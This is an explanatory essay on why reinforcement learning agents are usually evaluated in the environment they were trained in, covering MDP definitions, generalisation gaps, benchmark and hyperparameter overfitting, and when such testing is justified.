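# Testing reinforcement learning agents in the environment they were trained in: why it is usual and when it is justified

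## Training, testing and what counts as the same environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board and video games, control simulated robots and, more recently, use a large language model to carry out tasks on a computer. They usually score these programs by same-environment testing, which means testing in the same game, simulator or task set in which the program learned. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) describes this as customary on the most common benchmarks. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluations of language-model agents still work this way, often on closely overlapping tasks. Such testing would be a basic mistake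 in most of machine learning, but in reinforcement learning it is sometimes sensible. Telling when it is requires a few definitions.

### The loop and the Markov decision process

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. The two interact in a loop. The environment presents a state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. Anything the agent cannot change at will counts as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors, even though they are inside its body, and the calculation of the reward. Changing what earns reward therefore changes the environment, even if the physical surroundings stay the same.

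The mathematical form of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as M = (S, A, R, T, p):

- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of actions.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′.
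- p(s₀) is the starting distribution, the probability of each state in which play can begin.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. An agent that plays from screen images may see only part of the state, in which case the theory adds a set of observations and is otherwise unchanged. Some definitions leave out p, but it matters a good deal for testing because, when it is included, two copies of a game that differ only in where the player starts are different environments.

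A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. An episode is one play-through, from a start drawn from p to an end such as a win, a death or a time limit. The return is the total reward in one episode:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ

Here R₁ is the reward for the first step, n is the number of steps, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Starting states, transitions and the policy itself can all involve chance, so we use the expected return, J_M(π) = E[G], which is the average return of policy π in environment M. Training searches for a policy that makes J_M(π) large. The subscript M shows that a policy's score is specific to an environment.

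As an invented example, suppose an agent moves on a grid of 5 by 5 cells. It starts in the bottom-left corner and can move one cell left, right, up or down. If it tries to move off the grid, it stays where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the episode ends then or after eight moves. Throughout training, the goal was in the top-right corner. The agent learned "four right, four up", and with γ = 1 it scores 1 in every episode, or 100%.

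### An evaluation run is not a test set

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the test set is kept separate from the training data. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* gives the rule: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that this is done in the hope that the test set will act as a fresh sample. It stops doing so if people repeatedly use it to choose between models.

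In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe how reinforcement learning agents were evaluated for the first benchmark results on a widely used collection of Atari games. Researchers trained an agent for a fixed period, switched learning off, then averaged its score over some further episodes of the same game, with no data set aside for testing. Machado and colleagues would drop the separate evaluation phase and report the average score over the last episodes of training, because they want agents that perform well while they are still learning.

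The average from an evaluation run is a good estimate of J_M(π), which is only roughly what training tries to increase, because most Atari agents train on discounted rewards while researchers report the undiscounted score. How much new experience goes into the estimate depends on M. If the starts and transitions involve plenty of chance, each evaluation episode is a new draw, and the run is fairly close to a supervised test. If the starts, transitions and policy involve no chance, the run repeats the same episode, so on the grid a thousand evaluation episodes contain exactly as much information as one. The original Atari platform was also deterministic, because each game began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same outcome.

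One could try to copy the supervised method more literally by recording the agent's experience and withholding part of it from learning. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this doesn't work well because the agent's own policy determines what experience it gathers. Withheld experience therefore only tests how well the agent uses data once it has them, and an agent that never explored beyond a small part of the game could pass. The split between training and testing has to be made in the environment instead. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, note that the only source of variation in an unmodified simulator is the random seed, the number that fixes the program's "random" draws, so the only possible split is between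 seeds.

### Moving the goal

If the goal moves to another cell and the policy stays the same, the agent collects its reward only when the new goal is on its old path. Excluding the start and the old goal, 23 of the 25 cells are available. The path "four right, four up" crosses seven of them, four along the bottom row and three up the right-hand column. If the new goal is equally likely to be in any of the 23 cells, the success rate is 7/23, or about 30%.

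The generalisation gap is the average return on the training environments minus the average return on held-out ones, meaning those that researchers kept out of training and used only for testing:

gap = J_train(π) − J_test(π) = 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) presents this as the natural translation of the supervised learning idea. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a slightly different version, subtracting the average over the full range of environments, including the training ones. In the grid example, this returns the old goal to the test cases, so the agent succeeds in 8 of 24 cases and the gap shrinks slightly, to 0.67.

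Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, ran a real experiment very similar to this. His grid is 7 by 7 with a wall around the edge, which leaves the same 25 open cells. He used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return from each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. After training on a single combination of start and goal, the agents completed 100% of training episodes and 7% of test episodes, in which the goal was somewhere new. The test figure is an average over 20 repetitions with ten test grids each. The policies still led towards the old goal, and in nearly all the test grids they contained endless loops, such as up from one cell and back down from the next.

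Whether the agents could have done better depends on what they could observe. If the goal is invisible, no policy can head straight for it, and failure is uninformative. *Observational Overfitting* deals with this by assuming that some single policy does best on average across the whole range of environments. Charniak's agents received the entire grid as input, including the goal, and he showed that other designs could use this information. Again with one training grid, agents trained with REINFORCE, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, completed 18% of test episodes. They completed 89% once he centred the map on the agent and built the grid's rotational and mirror symmetry into the network.

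The gap has weaknesses as a measure. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. The held-out environments may also be easier or harder than the training ones. In the grid, for example, if γ = 0.9, the original goal is eight moves away and worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, while the other 23 cells are all nearer and so worth more. An ideal agent that always walks straight to the goal would average about 0.74 on those cells, giving it a gap of minus 0.26. The fixed path would average 0.23, so its gap would fall from 0.70 to 0.25 even though the agent behaves exactly as before. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at test performance first and treating the gap as a supplement, which seems right.

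They also mention in a footnote that the gap is always zero if the training and test environments are identical. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for both the agent that memorised one path and the ideal agent.

### Degrees of sameness

"The same environment" is a matter of degree. The table continues the illustration, with γ back at 1.

| Test condition | What differs from training | On the grid | Score of "four right, four up" |
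|---|---|---|---|
| Identical start and seed | Nothing | Same corner, same goal | 100% |
| New start | The first state of the episode | Agent begins in any of the 23 other cells, goal unmoved | 100% |
| New level | The layout, within the same game | Goal in any of the 23 other cells | About 30% |
| Changed rules | What actions do, or what earns reward | "Left" and "right" swap effects | 0% |
| Different environment | States, actions and task together | An online shop | None: the shop has no "right" or "up" |

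The perfect score in the second row may be surprising. Pushing against the edge uses up a move but has no other effect, so four presses of "right" and four of "up" end in the top-right corner from anywhere on the grid. An experimenter who varied only the start might conclude that the agent was robust and miss the failure shown in the next row.

Researchers produce new starts in several ways. Machado and colleagues describe Atari evaluations that begin with a random number of idle moves, and others that begin from positions sampled from a human's game. Zhang and colleagues drew starts from new seeds and called success on them "within-task" generalisation. Even this mild change can expose a weak policy. In Thrower, a simulated task of throwing a ball into a box whose position varies with the seed, agents trained on one seed averaged about −101 on 100 test seeds, while agents trained on 100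 seeds averaged about −50 (closer to zero is better). Zhang and colleagues also tested agents on a wider range of starts than in training, and classified this as "out-of-task" generalisation, along with changes to transitions and rewards. This is consistent with the definition of an MDP, since widening the start distribution p gives a different M.

The usual next step is to test the agent on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues built the game CoinRun for this purpose. It generates each level from a seed, so there are always levels the agent hasn't seen. For language-model agents, the equivalent is testing on unseen tasks in a familiar environment. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) call this the most basic form of generalisation test, and give the example of shopping on eBay after training on Amazon. They add that much of the reported evidence that reinforcement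 learning generalises is of this kind. They focus instead on the case in the last row of the table, where tools, states and goals all change substantially.

The line between a new level and changed rules is blurrier than the table makes it look. Formally, moving the goal changes R, which is a change of rules, unless the definition of a state includes the goal's position. People call it a new level because it feels like the same game. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018)

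's own description, covers two regimes: interpolation, where the test settings resemble those in training, and extrapolation, where they differ.

Witty and colleagues use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" differently. By interpolation they mean coping with states that the agent could have reached in its training environment but doesn't reach under its own policy. By extrapolation they mean coping with states that no sequence of actions could have produced there. They class changes to the transition rules as transfer.

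The word "generalisation" has the same problem. Researchers use it for every row of the table except the first, and older work in reinforcement learning uses it for coping with new states inside a single MDP. Witty and colleagues apply it to the first row too, counting good performance on the states an agent normally meets, which they call "repetition", as the weakest kind of generalisation. The more common usage, which excludes repetition, is clearer. Under either usage, readers learn little from "the agent generalises" unless the writer specifies the row.

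### What a score can support

A second agent on the grid could read the goal's position and walk to it. Both agents would score 100% in the training environment, but if the goal were moved, the second would still score 100% and the first about 30%. The training score is accurate for both agents and shows that each policy reaches this goal from this corner. That may be enough for someone who will only use the agent in that environment. The score cannot show that an agent has learned to find goals, because the first agent hasn't and gets the same score.

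Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, make much the same distinction. They accept testing in the training environment for an agent that will operate only there, but hold that claims about reasoning or generalisation need "something more than simply running a trained agent in the environment". Many claims fall between these two, including the claims that a learning algorithm is better than its rivals, that a policy will withstand small disturbances, and that it will work across a target distribution (the range of environments in which people mean to use it). A high score can mislead because the policy fits its own experience too closely (data overfitting) or because the learning algorithm fits its benchmark too closely (environment overfitting). The question is which of these claims a same-environment score can support, and what further evidence the others need.

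## Why testing in the training environment became usual

Researchers in the field know that this custom looks odd to outsiders. In a blog post about the CoinRun work of Cobbe and colleagues, OpenAI complained that people still benchmarked agents in their training environments, although it was common knowledge that agents overfit: "This would be like testing on your training set in supervised learning!" The complaint is fair if the agent is meant to cope with other environments. But researchers had reasons for following the custom, and most of those reasons still apply.

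### Reasons for the custom

One reason is mathematical: the goal in reinforcement learning theory is to find a policy π that maximises J_M(π), the expected return in environment M. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, accordingly defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as a process that receives an MDP and produces a policy that maximises reward in it. Running the finished policy in M directly checks whether the algorithm has done this. In supervised learning, by contrast, the aim is to predict well on new examples, so a score on the training examples is only a proxy. Castro adds that an algorithm that does well on one set of MDPs should ideally do well on a new one too, but J_M(π) does not include this aim.

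Another reason is the supply of data. A supervised data set is usually fixed, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting, and anyone with a simulator can generate more episodes. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) concludes that data overfitting, where a policy fails on fresh experience from its own environment, is typically not a concern for agents that learn by interacting. The evaluator can test on new episodes each time instead of setting data aside. This only works if the new episodes differ from the old ones, which they did not in the deterministic Atari games.

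The wish to compare algorithms also pushes researchers towards environments that others have already used. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted reinforcement learning to have something like the University of California, Irvine's collection of data sets, which helped to make supervised methods practical by letting researchers compare very different ones directly. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how a well-known environment can help reveal faults in a new algorithm. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A fairly simple agent can find a good policy within a dozen or so episodes, so if a new algorithm needs far more, its inventor knows that something is wrong. The paper also advises testing a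 rival algorithm in an environment where its inventors did well, since they presumably worked hard on tuning it.

On Atari games, the length of training adds to the pressure, because few people want to re-run everyone else's algorithms. Machado and colleagues reported in 2017 that it was fairly standard to train for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play in real time, so that results could be compared with those published for Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the deep Q-learning program that made the games popular as a benchmark.

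Results are less comparable than they look, though, because two papers can use the same game but different environments. Castro gives the example of games where the player has several lives. Two popular software libraries end an episode when the game is over, while two others by default end it whenever the player loses a life. This choice can greatly affect DQN's score. It changes the MDP's transitions, so M is different even though the game has the same name.

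Finally, environments take a lot of work to build. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) describes a typical training environment as having a core that takes in actions and gives out observations and rewards, a simulator that computes what happens, and an adapter that translates between the two. Good environments also take a long time to mature. Patterson and colleagues trace Mountain Car to a 1990 doctoral thesis, where it had continuous actions and a reward for reaching the goal. Sutton and Barto later changed the shape of the hill, the actions and the reward, and their version was the standard for over 20 years. In 2016 a new software library changed it again by cutting episodes off after 200 steps.

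A new environment may turn out to be impossible, trivial or accidentally favourable to its builder's own algorithm. The builder also has to tune every rival algorithm again and can't use any of the older results. Patterson and colleagues think that using an existing environment is sometimes both easier and more scholarly.

They are less happy about what happens once algorithms have gone from terrible to mediocre on a benchmark. Reviewers start to demand that each new algorithm beat a growing list of earlier ones, and dismiss experiments in simpler environments as too easy. People then overfit to the benchmark to get ever smaller improvements.

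### How a designer overfits

Whiteson and colleagues had described the mechanism in their two papers. The unlimited supply of episodes protects against data overfitting, but it also lets an algorithm's designer learn as much as they like about the benchmark. They can try any number of state representations, starting estimates and learning rates, and keep whatever scores best. Each round builds some of the designer's knowledge of the environment into the algorithm. The result is environment overfitting, where the algorithm does badly in other environments it was meant for.

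For example, suppose a designer notices that the goal in the previous section's grid is always in the top-right corner, and sets the agent's starting estimates so that it expects reward there. The agent will learn faster than its rivals. New episodes on the same grid won't expose the trick, because the policy the agent learns is good on that grid. But if the goal moves, the agent will waste its first episodes searching the wrong corner, and may well learn more slowly than an agent that started with no expectations.

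The same thing can happen in supervised learning, but the shortage of data gives some protection there. A designer who has only a limited sample can't be sure what distribution it came from, so the safest course is to submit a method that works across all the plausible ones. A designer with a simulator doesn't have this uncertainty, and so has less reason to submit a method that works more broadly.

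Whiteson and colleagues give an extreme example using Mountain Car, where the best policy is already known from earlier research. Someone could submit a "learning algorithm" that follows this policy from the first episode and never changes it. No algorithm that actually learns could beat it, because a real learner has to make mistakes first. A standard evaluation would therefore rank it as the best learning algorithm, although it cannot learn and would fail at almost any other task.

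The score is accurate, as it was for the memorised path on the grid, but treating it as evidence about learning is a mistake. In their view, tailoring an algorithm is harmless as long as the algorithm suits the whole range of environments in which people will use it.

Whiteson and colleagues assume a self-interested designer for the sake of argument, not to accuse anyone of cheating. They want a test on which even that designer could do well only by building a good agent. They accept that results from a single environment can mean something if designers make a good-faith effort to leave out what they know about it, as researchers regularly do with Mountain Car. But prior knowledge can slip in unnoticed, so readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better algorithm or from a designer who knows the benchmark better.

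In their 2009 paper, Whiteson and colleagues write that researchers usually measured performance on a few problems and reported, for each one, the version of the algorithm that scored best. This hides the work of finding that version. Researchers have to repeat that work for every new problem, and it is especially burdensome if the agent has to earn reward while it is learning.

### Testing on a distribution of environments

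Their remedy is to test each algorithm on many environments that the designer can't predict individually. They first used it in the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, which some of them helped to organise. Formally, a generalised environment is a pair

G = (Θ, µ)

where Θ is a set of environments, each of them an MDP, and µ gives the probability of drawing each one. If S_x(θ) is the score that agent x earns in environment θ, then its overall score is

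E[S_x(θ)], with θ drawn from µ.

The evaluator estimates this by sampling environments and averaging the results. In the competition's helicopter task, for instance, the agent had to hover as close as possible to a fixed point, and each trial had a different wind that the agent did not know in advance. To write down G, the evaluator must also state the target distribution, including how much each kind of environment matters.

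The agent keeps learning during the test. It gathers experience and earns its score under the same new θ, so in one sense this is still same-environment testing, but the evaluator prevents the designer from studying that θ beforehand. A generalised environment therefore tests a learning algorithm. To find out whether a finished policy works elsewhere, researchers have to stop the learning first.

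Whiteson and colleagues propose three versions. In the open version, everybody knows G. The designer can draw as many environments from it as they like for tuning, and the evaluator then draws new ones for the test. This protects against data overfitting, because the test generates fresh experience, and against environment overfitting, because the designer doesn't know which environments will come up. It doesn't help if G is a poor model of the target distribution. Someone building a helicopter may have only a rough idea of typical winds, so an agent could do very well with the winds in G and badly with real ones. Whiteson and colleagues call this uncertainty overfitting.

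The secret version deals with that by hiding G. The designer gets only a fixed set of tuning environments and has to build an agent that would cope with any G that might plausibly have produced them. This is much closer to supervised learning. It also means that nobody needs to write down Θ and µ, as long as someone can produce sample environments. But a trusted third party has to keep G secret. That is feasible for a competition, where all the agents take the test at about the same time, but probably not for comparing papers published years apart.

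The meta-generalised version gives the same protection without the secrecy. It replaces the single G with a distribution over many:

H = (Γ, τ)

Here Γ is a set of generalised environments and τ gives their probabilities. Each round of testing draws one G from Γ and keeps it fixed while the agent faces a series of environments from it. In the helicopter case, a round might correspond to one region with its own typical winds, and the agent could learn about the region as well as each day's weather. The environments within a round are related, so one can't merge everything into a single distribution. This kind of testing could require a prohibitive number of trials. Someone still has to choose τ, and a designer can fit an agent to H just as they could to G.

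Averaging scores across many environments is a problem because the scale of the rewards in an MDP is arbitrary. Suppose agent X scores −100 in one environment and 0 in another, while agent Y scores −120 and 5. X has the better average, at −50 against −57.5. If the evaluator multiplies all the rewards in the second environment by ten, Y's average rises to −35 and Y wins, although neither agent has changed its behaviour. Whiteson and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the probability that X outscores Y in a randomly drawn environment. This is calculated by counting wins, so rescaling doesn't affect it.

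### The tile-coding experiment

Whiteson and colleagues ran an experiment with tile coding to show that their method could reveal something ordinary tests miss. Tile coding is a simple way for an agent to estimate values when the state consists of continuous numbers, such as the car's position and speed. It lays several overlapping grids over the possible states and learns a weight for each cell. The agent needs to know the range of each number to lay out a grid.

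In a single environment, the designer can find the range by running the simulator a few times, so an agent that worked it out for itself would have no visible advantage. Such an agent should have a large advantage when there are many environments with different ranges.

Whiteson and colleagues compared three families of agents, all of which learned with the same standard algorithm, Sarsa(λ):

- The adaptive agents knew nothing about the ranges. They spread their grid over the values seen so far, and when a value fell outside it, they stretched the grid and carried the old weights over to the new cells.
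- The fixed-range agents used a range wide enough to cover every environment in the experiment.
- The informed agents, which Whiteson and colleagues call cheaters, received the exact range for each environment.

The tasks came from three standard benchmarks: Mountain Car, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and Puddle World (reaching a goal while avoiding puddles). The generalised environment for each benchmark varied in three ways. Actions had random noise in their effects, with the maximum size drawn from between 0 and 0.5. A random series of transformations shifted, stretched, flipped or bent the numbers the agent observed, without destroying any information. The start of each episode was either always the same or random, with equal probability.

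For tuning, each family had 3,024 configurations, one for every combination of seven learning rates, nine values of λ (which controls how far back the agent spreads credit for a reward), four grid counts, four cell counts per dimension and three ways of combining the variables. Each configuration had one trial of 70,000 steps in each of 25 tuning environments, a total of 75,600 trials per family for each task. The configuration with the highest average reward per episode then had one trial in each of 100 new environments.

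The fixed-range agents did badly because a fixed grid has to span the widest range of values across all versions of a task. In a hypothetical task where positions run from 0 to 1 in one version and from 0 to 100 in another, each cell of an eight-cell grid would be 12.5 wide. Every position in the first version would fall into the same cell, so the agent couldn't tell them apart. The adaptive agents did significantly better than the fixed-range agents on all three tasks (p < 0.05) and roughly matched the informed ones. When the agents were compared by number of wins, the adaptive agent was more likely than not to beat the fixed-range agent on every task, and neither the adaptive nor the informed agent was reliably ahead of the other.

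Whiteson and colleagues then pooled the three tasks into one larger generalised environment. The adaptive and informed agents again performed too similarly to tell which was better. On the separate tasks, the same agent had mostly done best by both average score and count of wins. In the pooled environment, however, the adaptive configuration with the highest average score was significantly worse by count of wins than the one that did best in pairwise contests.

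Whiteson and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration. They chose the variations to favour the adaptive agents, and they say that the distribution doesn't reflect any real uncertainty. How badly the fixed-range agents lost depends on how much the transformations stretch the numbers, so the result is weak evidence about how tile coding performs in practice. The experiment shows that a test on many environments can clearly reveal a useful ability that single-environment tests miss, but it doesn't measure how much environment overfitting there was in published research.

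### The Atari games and their split

The best-known attempt to make such a safeguard routine came with the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform that gave researchers access to dozens of Atari games. Machado and colleagues recount that in 2013 its creators divided the games into a "training" set of five (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and a "test" set. Researchers were to use only the training games to choose hyperparameters, the settings a person fixes before learning begins, such as the learning rate. They would then evaluate the agent on the test games.

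The names are a little misleading, because an agent started again in each test game, learned there, and got its score there. It did not use a policy it had learned on a training game such as Asterix. The split kept the test games out of the designer's tuning, much like the secret version of a generalised environment, except that anybody could look at the test games. A researcher who followed it perfectly would have good evidence that an algorithm could learn new Atari games without special adjustment, but no evidence that any one policy worked outside the game it was learned in.

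Later researchers followed the split inconsistently. Machado and colleagues found that some chose hyperparameters using the entire collection of games, and some optimised them separately for each game. The collection was meant to test whether one agent could do well in many games without game-specific information, and optimising for each game defeats that purpose. Machado and colleagues recommended returning to the split.

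Castro wrote in 2025 that using separate games for tuning and evaluation had "become less common", and that papers now presented results on a single set. Many papers use only some of the games to save computation, and the selection varies between papers. Castro recommends that researchers say which games they used for tuning and which for evaluation, ideally with no overlap, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation games.

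### Choosing hyperparameters

Knowledge of a benchmark gets into an algorithm mainly through its hyperparameters, and reinforcement learning has no standard way to choose them without using the benchmark. In supervised learning, researchers can use cross-validation, in which they repeatedly hold back a different part of the training data and keep the settings that do best on the parts held back. Patterson and colleagues say that reinforcement learning has no equivalent procedure. Most people try many settings in the environment and report the best.

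This inflates scores even before any question of other environments arises. Let h be a hyperparameter setting, G the score of a run, and Ḡ_h the average score of a few runs with that setting. Then

E[max_h Ḡ_h] ≥ max_h E[G | h]

The best observed average tends to be higher than the true average of the best setting, because luck partly determines which setting scores best. Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias. Suppose that 100 settings are equally good, each with a true average of 50. Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and each setting gets three runs. The best of the 100 averages will be about 64, compared with about 59 if there were only ten settings. A researcher can therefore raise the reported score by trying more settings, without improving the algorithm.

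The usual solution is to choose a setting in one stage, then run it again with new random seeds in a second. In the example, the second stage would bring the score back to about 50. Patterson and colleagues consider this a reasonable place to start, and much better than the one-stage tuning and tuning by hand that they describe as common. However, the first stage may pick a poor setting by chance, and the second stage will measure that setting precisely without showing that it was a poor choice. More importantly here, new seeds only supply fresh experience of the same environment, so they guard against data overfitting but not environment overfitting.

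Researchers who want a fair comparison have good reason to tune every algorithm on the benchmark, but this leaves all the algorithms fitted to it. Patterson and colleagues illustrate the need for tuning with Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. When they ran DQN with default settings chosen for a different environment, it looked far worse than a supposedly new algorithm. Tuning DQN for Lunar Lander greatly improved its performance.

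The Atari split required researchers to choose settings on some environments and fix them for the rest. Patterson and colleagues say this approach could imitate a realistic situation, in which an engineer has several simulators related to the real system, but that how to pick the environments for tuning is poorly understood. They generally advise against reporting results for the settings that did best in each environment.

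Several of the same researchers measured the effects in a second paper, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024). They propose that each algorithm should use a single hyperparameter setting for all environments. They run every setting a few times in every environment and put the scores on a common scale, where 0.25 means a result better than a quarter of all results in that environment. They pick the setting with the best average score, then run it many more times.

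They tried this on four algorithms and six small environments, including Mountain Car, Acrobot and Lunar Lander. Compared with tuning for each environment separately, some scores fell by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One algorithm, a neural network agent that looked reliable with separate tuning, did worse than random play in two of the six environments. The ranking of the four algorithms stayed the same. This is fairly direct evidence of the overfitting that Whiteson and colleagues had warned about, although the environments were small and the algorithms few.

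Tuning separately for each environment also gave unreliable rankings. Patterson and colleagues ran each combination of algorithm, setting and environment 250 times to find the true order, then simulated 10,000 papers that each used far fewer runs. With three runs per setting, the order was wrong in 54% of the simulated papers in one environment, 47% in another and 7% in the easiest case. Even with 30 runs, it was wrong in 22% of them in Acrobot. When the simulated papers instead used a single setting across environments, the overall order was correct in all 10,000, with only three runs per setting for tuning.

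They then tested a version of the Atari split. In each simulated experiment, they chose settings on two of the six environments, picked at random, and evaluated those settings on all six. The ranking of the algorithms now varied widely between experiments, even with 100 tuning runs for each setting. They conclude that tuning on a subset is not a safe way to save computation because these algorithms are too sensitive.

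That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Castro's advice to keep the two sets apart. However, two environments out of six is a very small tuning set, and the result doesn't show that a larger and more varied one would fail. The instability is also informative because it reflects how settings that suit one environment can be terrible in another, which someone with a new problem needs to know. Tuning on all six environments gives a steadier ranking but leaves none for testing the algorithm with settings chosen elsewhere. Repeating the split many times with different tuning sets, and reporting the spread, would provide both a steadier ranking and that test, but would take considerable computation.

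### Tuning and reporting in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have mostly kept the old habits in recent papers. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) call a sweep over hyperparameter values the standard approach in the literature, and note that people use it even when the simulator is only a stand-in for a real system where the agent will have to learn. In a real system, nobody can undo the consequences of trying a bad setting.

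Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, has 25 hyperparameters. A researcher who wants to compare a new algorithm with Rainbow in VizDoom, a simulator built on a first-person shooting game, might follow the procedure in the original Rainbow paper. The researcher would make a copy of the simulator for each sensitive hyperparameter, try each value for a million steps and keep the best, then start the run that will appear in the paper. The published learning curve starts from zero, as if the agent were new to the game, and leaves out the experience used to choose its settings.

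Vandergrift and colleagues also find that most papers report evaluation rollouts, which are runs done at intervals during training with learning switched off. The policy usually takes no exploratory actions in these runs, so scores tend to be higher than those the agent earned while learning. When Vandergrift and colleagues tested two common algorithms, the gap was noticeable but not very big.

*A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of how agents should represent rotations in space, illustrates the reasons for the custom. The researchers used an automated search to optimise the hyperparameters for each environment, except in two families of simulated robot tasks. There they reused settings from earlier work on the same tasks, in one case explicitly to stay consistent with earlier results. This saves effort and keeps the numbers comparable,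 but the results can't show how the methods would perform with settings chosen on other tasks.

Some of the recommended safeguards only concern seeds. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), settings for reinforcement learning algorithms that are tuned on very few random seeds often do poorly on other seeds, and the remedy is to use separate seeds for tuning and evaluation. This is worth doing and takes little effort, but like the two-stage method, it stays within one environment.

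*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), a paper on machine learning more generally, compares models tuned on a separate validation set with models tuned directly on the test set, which textbooks forbid. Tuning on the test set produced significant overfitting on every benchmark, but it rarely changed the ranking of the models as long as all of them were tuned this way. If this carried over to reinforcement learning, same-environment scores would be too high but could still show which algorithm was better on a given benchmark.

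The result probably carries over only in part. It is hard to tune two algorithms equally when one has 25 hyperparameters and the other has five, and when the researcher has spent months on one of them. The result also concerns rankings on the benchmark itself, whereas people usually want to know which algorithm will do better on something else. Even within the Atari collection, Castro found that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow could change dramatically from one subset of games to another.

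## When testing in the training environment is justified

The main defence of testing an agent in its training environment is that the agent may never be used anywhere else. In that case, Foley and colleagues consider it "perfectly reasonable to overfit the agent's policy to that environment". For instance, a program that controls the lifts in one building doesn't need to work for the lifts next door.

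"Overfit" is a slightly unfortunate word for this, since it normally describes a fault. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting, which tailors an algorithm to the target distribution at the expense of environments outside it, from overfitting, which tailors it to the test at the expense of the target distribution. By these definitions, fitting is always desirable and overfitting never is. The same distinction applies to policies. On the grid from the first section, "four right, four up" fits if the goal will always be in the top-right corner, and overfits if the goal will move. People who say a bit of overfitting is useful because it lets an agent specialise usually have a smaller target distribution in mind.

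Foley and colleagues add that for Atari games, testing and deployment are effectively the same, though hardly anyone needs a program that plays Breakout. Whiteson and colleagues observe that a score can matter for its own sake if the test exactly matches a real problem, but that most research results are supposed to represent performance on something wider. The deployment argument therefore justifies testing in the training environment much better for an agent that someone will use than for a benchmark result.

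### The score over a target distribution

Let D be the target distribution. The score that matters to the user is the average of the policy's expected returns over D:

J_D(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from D

If D is a finite list of environments, this is the sum of P(M) × J_M(π), where P(M) is the probability of environment M. If D contains only the training environment M₀, then P(M₀) = 1 and

J_D(π) = J_M₀(π)

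When an agent will be used only in the environment it was trained in, testing it there estimates the performance the user cares about. Testing it in a held-out environment would only measure how well it performs where it will never be used.

Now suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, the agent scores 0.95 in training, and there is a 10% chance that it will face a different environment, where its expected return is some unknown x. Then

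J_D(π) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × x = 0.855 + 0.1x

so the true score is between 0.855 and 0.955. More generally, with a training score s and a probability ε of a different environment, it is between (1 − ε)s and (1 − ε)s + ε. The range is lopsided for a good agent. Here the score could fall by 0.095 but rise by only 0.005, so ignoring the other environment is much more likely to flatter the agent than to do it an injustice.

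The lower bound depends on there being a minimum possible return. If the agent controls a machine and a crash counts as −100, the same 10% chance could bring the average down to 0.855 − 10, or about −9.1. ε is also a guess about how people will use the agent, and it can't be estimated by testing in M₀.

### What to check

Nobody can prove that D contains a single environment, but it is possible to check the usual ways in which the assumption fails:

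- **Dynamics.** Actions have the same effects in use as in testing, including any delays, and the reward still measures what the user wants.
- **Starts.** Episodes begin in the same states, with the same frequencies.
- **Other agents.** Opponents, partners and customers behave as they did in training. They help to determine what follows each action, so they are part of the environment.
- **Drift.** The environment will not change during the period of use.
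- **Fresh episodes.** Anyone who keeps the best of several policies scores it again on new episodes, to remove maximisation bias.
- **The claim.** It concerns this policy in this environment, and does not extend to other environments or to the agent's powers of reasoning.

Drift is the hardest of these to check because testing comes before use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe four sources of drift. An agent can change its own environment, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. Seasons, markets, ageing hardware and other outside causes can also change the environment. Owners or regulators may change the goal. The agent may also encounter situations that never came up in its finite training, including rare disasters.

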